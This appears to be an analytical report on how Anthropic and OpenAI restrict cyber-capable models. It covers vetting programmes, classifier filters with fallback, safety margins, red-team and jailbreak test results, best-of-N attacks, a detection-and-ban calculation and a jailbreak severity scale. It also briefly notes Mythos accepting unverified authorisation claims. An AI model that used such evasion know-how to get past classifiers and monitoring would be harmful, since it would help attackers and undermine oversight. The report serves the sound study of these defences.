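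Anthropic argues for giving access to a small group because the head start lasts only a few months. In that time, the most valuable patches are those for software that billions of people use, and a few dozen organisations control much of that software. People who install a Firefox patch benefit from Glasswing without using Mythos. A small group is also easier to supervise.

Both arguments seem right, but for different stages. An invitation list makes sense for the first few weeks, but becomes harder to defend over the following months, as more of the remaining risk lies with organisations that nobody thought to invite. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large-scale projects of this kind. Six months later, Anthropic was still selecting the participants itself, with the US government involved for the top tier.

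OpenAI also has to pick winners. One factor it weighs is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement that an automated identity check can't settle. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. As of December, a verified individual may get more from Anthropic than from OpenAI in one respect. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards and have to choose an older model if they want fewer refusals. The contrast from April is therefore out of date, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic's scheme is more generous overall, because the two companies' standard safeguards aren't equally strict.

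### How restricted access fails without a jailbreak

Restricted access to Mythos Preview reportedly failed on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had used the model since its announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story came out, about two weeks after the announcement.

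Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the problem had stayed within the vendor's environment and had not affected Anthropic's own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Details about who the users were and what they did come from Bloomberg, not from Anthropic.

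The group reportedly used Mythos Preview on servers where it was already running, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights, so headlines that called this a "leak" of the model were misleading. Anthropic could still shut such users out once it found them. Worryingly, according to Bloomberg, a journalist learned about the group before the company had stopped it.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the unauthorized access "was bound to happen". Although Anthropic had approved only about 40 companies, he reckoned that thousands of people inside them had access. A failure does become more likely as more people have access. Suppose each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then about 10% with 1,000 people and about 63% with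 10,000. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but the chance also rises with the number of people for any other small individual risk, which is a drawback of OpenAI's broader approach. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. He gave no evidence for this, and it doesn't follow from one group getting in with a contractor's help.

Many of the current rules guard against this sort of failure. Hardware keys make stolen passwords less useful, short-lived API keys limit how long a thief can use them, and caps on users limit how many people could share an account. None of these rules stops an approved employee from running a request for a friend. The labs depend on monitoring for that, which is why Anthropic insists on keeping data. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service can't join the programme yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human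 review of automated warnings.

Resale defeats verification because the lab has checked the reseller, not the person typing the requests. OpenAI bans Daybreak members from reselling access, passing on requests for others or building the access into products for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for every service a member offers to clients. It accepts services in which the member's own staff operate Claude and customers receive only the finished work, but it doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* follows a similar principle for security vendors. A dishonest reseller can ignore the contract, so the ban mainly gives the lab grounds to close an account once it notices the resale.

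Customer checks offer no protection if someone steals the weights from the lab's servers. They help a little against distillation, which requires accounts. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 30 September post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign, so labs already have to deal with this.

### Who is left out?

Small security firms face the most demanding paperwork. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent CVE credit in its own name. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. A self-employed tester without an accreditation or CVE credit can't meet those conditions, however good their work is. Small firms often serve clients too small to have a security team, so delays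 in approving outside work also affect those clients.

Independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers at either company. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires the Red Team tier, which is awkward for a researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer. The labs have a reason for excluding individuals, since a lone applicant has no employer to supervise or vouch for the work. Individuals also have less protection when the process goes wrong. OpenAI removed some people's Daybreak Blue access after what it called its own error in the verification system, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back.

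Open-source maintainers have had more help than the other groups. Besides the credits and the free scanner, Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access as individuals. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) also introduced a programme that sends engineers to organisations protecting power grids, water systems and transport networks, and admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI has a comparable scheme. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that local governments, nonprofits and maintainers can register for access, training and technical help. This kind of support probably matters more to a small water utility than its access tier, because a utility with no security staff can't do much with a less restricted model.

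Organisations outside the United States depend on decisions made there for their access, and the export controls in June showed how quickly the US government could interrupt it. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted American organisations until the October change. Foreign companies can now apply for all three tiers, but one that wants to test its country's power grid with the least restricted version has to pass a review involving the US government. It may not want to tell another state which critical systems it plans to test or suspects are weak. OpenAI's Daybreak is available only in some regions, and people elsewhere can't qualify by proving who they are.

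## How can the same model be sold to everyone?

Most customers never apply for a verification programme. They buy Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, released in September, confirms that their weights are identical. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November versions differ only in that Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic charges the same for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

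Anthropic left the hacking skills in Fable and put a filter in front of them. Training the skills away would be difficult, because a model that got worse at breaking into programs would probably get worse at fixing them too. Programmers whose work never triggers a block get a model that Anthropic says performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. But if the filter misses a harmful request, Fable still has the skills to help with it.

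### What happens to a request

Fable 5.1 screens requests in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple detector that runs on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe checks all traffic and flags anything that seems to involve cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then checks the flagged conversation, and the system combines the two outputs to decide whether to block it. The probe presumably saves money, since running a second language model on every request would be expensive.

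Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, variations of them that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. So a developer who asks for a summary of a folder could trigger a block because of a document in it they have never opened.

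Fable answers requests that pass. If a request fails in one of Claude's apps, an older Opus model usually answers it in the same conversation, which is called a fallback. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which can trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they can reword the request.

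Developers who reach Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, their program receives an empty or unfinished answer marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. When the fallback moves a conversation to another model, the API sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but one false alarm can leave a coding agent with the weaker model for much of a long job.

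Fable 5.2 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests, as Fable 5 did in June. Requests about biology and chemistry now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic probably keeps the older model for cybersecurity because Opus 5 is good at writing exploits. In a test on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed, Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, and Mythos 5.1 in 245.

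Anthropic also uses this blocking system to protect its business. One blocked category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. Another covers attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which get no fallback.

### What should the classifiers block?

In July, Anthropic published a list of four categories of cybersecurity request, with examples of each:

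| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
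| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Prohibited requests are those that help attackers far more than they help defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software to test it, but blocks these techniques because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

In the earlier example, a program never checks the length of a user's name. If a programmer notices the missing check and asks Fable to add it, the request is benign. If the programmer hasn't noticed it and asks Fable to look through the code for common mistakes, the request is low-risk dual-use. If the same programmer asks for a name that would make the program run commands, the request is for an exploit and belongs in the high-risk category.

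The rule about finding flaws is hard to apply because it depends on what other models can do. People request a search in the same words whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would spot, so the classifier may have little evidence of which it is until Fable has found something. The boundary also moves, because a flaw that only Fable can find today becomes low-risk once several rival models can find it too.

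By September Anthropic had adopted a simpler rule. Any customer can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled software. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule is rough, because attackers can read open-source code too.

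Anthropic's own results make the change look reasonable, though. One of its tests asks a model to find a new flaw in open-source software and then develop it into an attack. Mythos 5.1 found at least a flaw that crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. Letting the public search source code with Fable therefore seems to give attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5, but letting the public write exploits with it would give attackers much more.

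### What a classifier can't know

A tester hired by a bank to break into its network does much the same things as a thief. Both look for a way in, try to gain wider permissions and move from one machine to the next. The important differences are who is doing the work and whether the bank has agreed to it, and the classifier can't establish either from the conversation. A thief can claim to have permission, or even paste in a signed letter, just as a tester can, and the classifier can't check with the bank.

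The main model can't verify a user's claim to be authorised either. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Training a model to be more suspicious would help less than it might seem, because honest testers can't offer better proof in a chat than dishonest ones can.

Anthropic blocks high-risk work for the public and collects the missing information through its verification programme. An experienced security researcher with good intentions can therefore get the same block as a criminal. Improving the classifier can solve only part of this problem. A better classifier can recognise that a request to repair a login page is harmless, but it can't determine who owns a login page that someone wants to attack, however well it is trained.

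### The safety margin

A classifier can be thought of as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks and blocking those above a cut-off. Some harmless requests look worse than some harmful ones, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off low enough to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

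The margin also gives some protection against minor jailbreaks. If a trick gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the request was likely in the margin and therefore probably harmless.

A wide margin affects many more ordinary users than attackers because ordinary users far outnumber attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and flags 5% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks but also interrupts 49,995 harmless sessions, so only about one flagged session in 500 is malicious.

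Now suppose Anthropic widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious sessions and flags 10% of the rest. It then interrupts 99,990 harmless sessions, about 50,000 more than before, and the users in those sessions get a worse answer. It also stops on average 0.9 more attacks.

If each interruption wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, the wider margin is worth it when the average extra attack it stops would have done more than about $55,000 of damage. A ransomware attack on a hospital could easily do more than that, but a clumsy attempt that would have failed anyway does none. Fallback strengthens the case for a wider margin, because an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually much less of a nuisance than no answer.

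The example also leaves out attackers who keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 70 attempts for an even chance. At 0.1%, they would need about 700, which gives Anthropic far more opportunity to notice and close the account. The wider margin therefore helps more against a persistent attacker than "one more attack" suggests. However, real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds wording that works can use it again.

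Anthropic can reduce false positives without narrowing the safety margin by improving the classifier's ability to tell requests apart or by permitting more. It reports having done both with Fable 5.1. Although Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was more capable, it found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cybersecurity remains one of the harder areas to classify. When a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges for the request if the subject is biology but not if it is cybersecurity. It charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives, and as of September cybersecurity was not one of them.

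### Tests with nobody trying to get past the filter

Before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks with fallback turned off, so blocked requests got no answer. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks.

This is a good result, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and nobody in it tried to evade the safeguards. It shows that the classifiers recognise an attack when a user asks for one openly. A real attacker can present the work as debugging, or split it into pieces that look innocent separately, and measuring how well the classifiers handle that requires a different kind of test.

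In everyday use, moreover, Opus 4.8 often answers a blocked request. The system card for Fable 5.1 makes a more modest claim that fits this better, that Fable gives an attacker no more help than the older Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that the two models performed almost identically.

An attacker can get useful help even without any uplift over Opus 4.8, since the older Opus 4.6 had already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Axios did report at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may block the request a second time. If it doesn't, the attacker gets roughly what an ordinary Opus subscription would have provided.

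### The layers behind the classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers and also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so this training affects both, and the model can still refuse vetted users who have the classifiers lifted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In a broader test of single harmful requests, not limited to cybersecurity, it gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than those models did. On Fable, the classifiers provide a second barrier when this training fails.

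Another layer is to review users' past activity, because some attacks can't be seen in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Each variation might look like an odd but harmless question, but the pattern is obvious when hundreds come from one account. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also become visible only when someone compares many requests.

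Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 to allow such comparisons. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had promised to store nothing. Those businesses had to give up that protection wherever they used Fable, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

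Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. At launch, the company also promised not to train new models on this data. The time limit protects customers, but it means a campaign spread over several months could escape notice if nothing in it triggers a flag.

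Some businesses would not accept these terms, and Anthropic has since loosened them. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers still have to store the data and let Anthropic's systems monitor it for misuse. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers.

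In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, suspending for them a safeguard that it had called a requirement in June. The risk was perhaps small if Anthropic knew these companies well and they were unlikely to attack anyone. But a stolen login at a trusted company is useful to an attacker partly because its activity looks legitimate, and without stored data a slow attack through such an account would be harder to spot.

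### OpenAI's default safeguards

OpenAI also sells its main models to everyone, with classifiers and trained refusals in place. Its React example from May showed two ways the ordinary GPT-5.5 might turn down the request for an exploit. The user might see a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for Trusted Access. Or the model might give a partial answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion, and offer to write something harmless instead, such as rules for spotting attacks in a system's logs.

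The main difference from Fable is that neither outcome in that example involved rerouting the request to a weaker model. With a safe completion, the user keeps the stronger model and gets its help with the harmless part of the job. A fallback may answer the whole request, but it uses an older model that then stays in place for the rest of the conversation. Fallback is better for someone whose harmless request the classifier has misjudged, because Opus 4.8 may do what they asked. A partial answer from the stronger model is probably more useful for someone who did ask for an exploit but only needs to know whether their server is safe.

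The companies also differ slightly on which dangerous work approved users can do. In its July list, Anthropic classed credential attacks and persistence (keeping hidden access to a system after breaking in) as high-risk dual use, a category it blocks for the public but can open to verified testers. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block activities including credential theft and persistence for people approved for Trusted Access, although GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive.

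## How far do jailbreaks undo the restriction?

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a customer who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the hacking skills that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Critics think this makes the restriction fragile, because the safeguards have to stop every attempt. A working jailbreak is often just text that can be posted online, and the people who copy it never have to pass an identity check. Criminals also have reason to keep trying, because one successful extortion can pay for many subscriptions. Anthropic avoided this problem in April by not selling Mythos Preview to the public.

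The record of earlier models supports the critics. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AISI had found some form of bypass for every system it had tested. Xander Davies reported the same 100% success rate in *State of Jailbreaks*, and found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). Labs therefore can't count on more capable models being harder to jailbreak.

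Some security executives were just as sceptical when Fable 5 came out. "Constraints at the interface don't change the underlying math," said Andrew Rubin, the head of the security company Illumio, in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. He expected attackers to go straight for the capability. They could do that with a stolen or openly published model, but they can reach a model on Anthropic's servers only through the interface. Etay Maor of Cato Networks was more careful in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, where he called the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thought they would slow attackers down but probably not stop those with the most time and money.

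### What each kind of jailbreak gives an attacker

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones. A minor jailbreak only gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin. In the earlier example of a program that never checks the length of a user's name, such a jailbreak might get Fable to point out the missing check. The attacker gains little, because plenty of other tools would find the same mistake.

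A narrow harmful jailbreak might get Fable to write an exploit for one program. The damage could be serious if thousands of servers run that program, but the attacker has to start again for the next target. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could use the same technique to get exploits for other programs, help with moving through a network, and ransomware to leave there. Davies similarly defines universal jailbreaks as bypasses that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model.

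Attacks take many steps, so a jailbreak also has to be reliable. Taking over AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps. If a jailbreak worked 90% of the time at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all 32 without a block would be about 3%. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a real attacker could retry a blocked step or do it by hand. But every retry gives the lab another chance to notice the attack, and an attacker who does the hard steps by hand needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

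### How Fable has held up in tests

To test the safeguards, Anthropic designed a set of realistic attacks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Some testers tested Fable itself, while others tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

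The table combines results from that system card, SC Media's summary of it, and Anthropic's September system card, which covers Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, which ran the bug bounties with Anthropic, also sells security testing for AI.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
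| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable safeguards | 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | One Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
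| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 code scenarios, 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to two questions |

Anthropic's launch claim that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak comes from the public bug bounty. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, although both models' safeguards used the same classifier. The number of hours is Anthropic's estimate. 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is an average of one every 36 seconds, which suggests many quick tries and relatively few long, careful attacks. The two successes were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

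AISI's testers got further in a few days, which suggests that expertise matters much more than the number of attempts. They attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards and within hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it so that Fable 5 sometimes carried out several steps of an attack with software tools. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still improving the technique when Anthropic put the model on sale.

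Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, so AISI's progress is consistent with the company's forecast. But that progress means a well-funded group with comparable skills could probably get something useful out of Fable 5 within a week.

Safeguards seem to be improving. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. Fable 5 appears to continue this trend, since a few hours were not enough to jailbreak it for long attacks. But AISI warned against such comparisons because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

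For attackers without that expertise, the evidence favours Anthropic. An outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, asked Fable 5 to help plan a cyberattack, develop exploits and evade defences, both directly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, and the partner found its safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. So someone who copies a known technique will probably fail. However, the test covered only single requests, and AISI's testers had developed their own technique.

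Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation and try again whenever Fable blocked it, for up to 400 turns. SC Media reports a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more complex, realistic ones. In a revised version of this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an AI hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. Anthropic was judging attacks on its own product, but it also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

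*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, is a more independent comparison of what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Anthropic is therefore not the only developer with strong safeguards, and weak safeguards are partly a developer's choice. An attacker who spent more might still break the models that held in this test.

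Anthropic released the version now on sale, Fable 5.2, in November with what it called strong cybersecurity safeguards. All these results are for earlier versions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well those safeguards work. A change to the model or its classifiers can fix old weaknesses or introduce new ones.

### Making attacks slow and detectable

Labs answer the argument that one successful jailbreak is enough by pointing out that an attacker usually fails many times first, and that the lab may close the account before any attempt works.

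A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with chance *d*. Let *S* be the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban. On the first attempt the attacker either succeeds, or fails and gets banned, or fails without a ban and is back at the start. This gives:

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives:

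*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If one attempt in a thousand works (*p* = 0.001) and 5% of failures lead to a ban (*d* = 0.05), the attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before being banned. If only 0.1% of failures lead to a ban (*d* = 0.001), the chance is about 50%. With no bans at all, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. So the same classifier can be a strong or weak barrier, depending on the monitoring behind it. When *p* and *d* are both small, doubling *d* helps about as much as halving *p*.

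The calculation assumes a single account and fixed chances, which is unrealistic for a determined attacker. With a 2% chance per account, 35 accounts give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. Opening that many takes money and effort, and the lab may notice that they are linked. The attacker can also learn from each block, which raises *p*, and from each ban, which lowers *d*. Once a technique works, it may keep working on new accounts until the lab changes the classifier.

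Outsiders don't know the real value of *d*. The best published clue is *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that asks Claude after each answer whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

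*d* would be far above 5% if every flag led to a ban, but flags are preliminary assessments. On a service with millions of conversations, a 1% false-positive rate means tens of thousands of flags on harmless ones, and Anthropic can't ban all those customers. The stronger classifier is also an AI system, so a jailbreak that got past both would not count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June their method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This is a good reason to use it, but it also shows that the older monitoring had serious gaps.

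Detection works best against someone who needs the model for a long campaign, such as a criminal group that attacks one company after another. It works less well against someone who needs a single exploit for a widely used program, because being banned an hour after getting it doesn't hurt them much.

The lab also has to react quickly when a technique spreads. In June, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, so it needed a way to decide which ones were severe.

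### Scoring a jailbreak

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Until then, labs and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws.

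The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

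The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or if it has already produced one exceptionally dangerous result.

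Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak got a model to find Log4Shell today, the model's output would be the same, but the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

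This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it means a jailbreak's severity score falls whenever another company releases a model that can do the same thing, even though attackers can now do more harm overall. The score also depends on how capable other models are judged to be, and the lab with the jailbroken model has an interest in rating them highly.

Discoverability is also hard to judge. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, but somebody else may find it the following week. The labs' separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses show how easily this can happen.

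By September, Anthropic was using the four axes in its own reporting. It said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to develop might not qualify as critical, so Anthropic's statement may not rule one out. The system card lists three outside testers of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but they do not include AISI, which had made the most progress against Fable 5.

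No industry-agreed version of the scale appears to have come out by early December. For now, the scale is mainly a tool Anthropic uses to describe jailbreaks of its own models.

### Does fixing code give the flaw away?

A deeper objection is that some of what the labs want to block is inseparable from ordinary programming. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and the corrected code shows where the flaw was. If Fable adds a length check to the program in the earlier example, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one lacked it. An attacker can paste in somebody else's open-source code, ask for improvements and use the changes to find the flaws. The request looks like one an honest programmer would make.

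Zvi Mowshowitz argued in June that no classifier can solve this, and that a lab has to either stop blocking such requests or remove much of the model's ability to code. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, raised the same problem about the jailbreak that led to the export controls, because that jailbreak relied on Fable 5's willingness to repair code. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, agreed with her that the reaction was absurd, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

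Anthropic replies that it is trying to block only some work on vulnerabilities. It wants to stop what it calls high-uplift finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. For ordinary flaws, it accepts the security community's long-held view that looking for flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

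The critics are largely right about finding and fixing flaws, because a classifier often can't tell in advance how hard a flaw will be to find. Anthropic has since moved towards their position by letting customers search source code for vulnerabilities, first with Opus 5 and then with Fable 5.1.

The objection is much weaker for exploits. If a patch contained everything an attacker needs, a weaker model that could see the patch should do nearly as well as a stronger one. The ExploitBench benchmark comes close to testing this. It gives a model a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch, and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches on the way to a full exploit. Anthropic found that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for GPT-5.5.

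The gap was even wider on the Firefox test, in which models try to turn known flaws into exploits. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. At least for a model like Opus 4.8, therefore, most of the difficult work comes after the flaw is found.

That later work is also easier for a classifier to recognise, because an exploit looks much less like routine programming than a repair does. In a check by Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. But nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could have done some useful work by then.

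An attacker can also combine models. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic concluded that its rules allowed the help given in all of them, because one was a repair and the other ten were defensive or educational. In four of those ten, the testers produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts of the attack. All the tasks involved publicly documented vulnerabilities.

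Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the four exploits don't show a real failure of the safeguards. But Anthropic gave no results from testing the weaker models alone. Such a test would be fairly easy to run and would show how much Fable's permitted help benefits an attacker.

Anthropic's position also depends on other models staying worse at writing exploits. Opus 5's success rate on the Firefox test was already about six times that of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, but attackers could use a comparable model without them to write exploits. They would then need Fable only to locate a flaw, and any customer can now use Fable to search source code for flaws.

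## Why did a reported jailbreak take Fable 5 offline in June 2026?

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced Anthropic to take it offline because researchers at Amazon had got past some of its safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the published evidence mostly supports that view. Customers still lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5.

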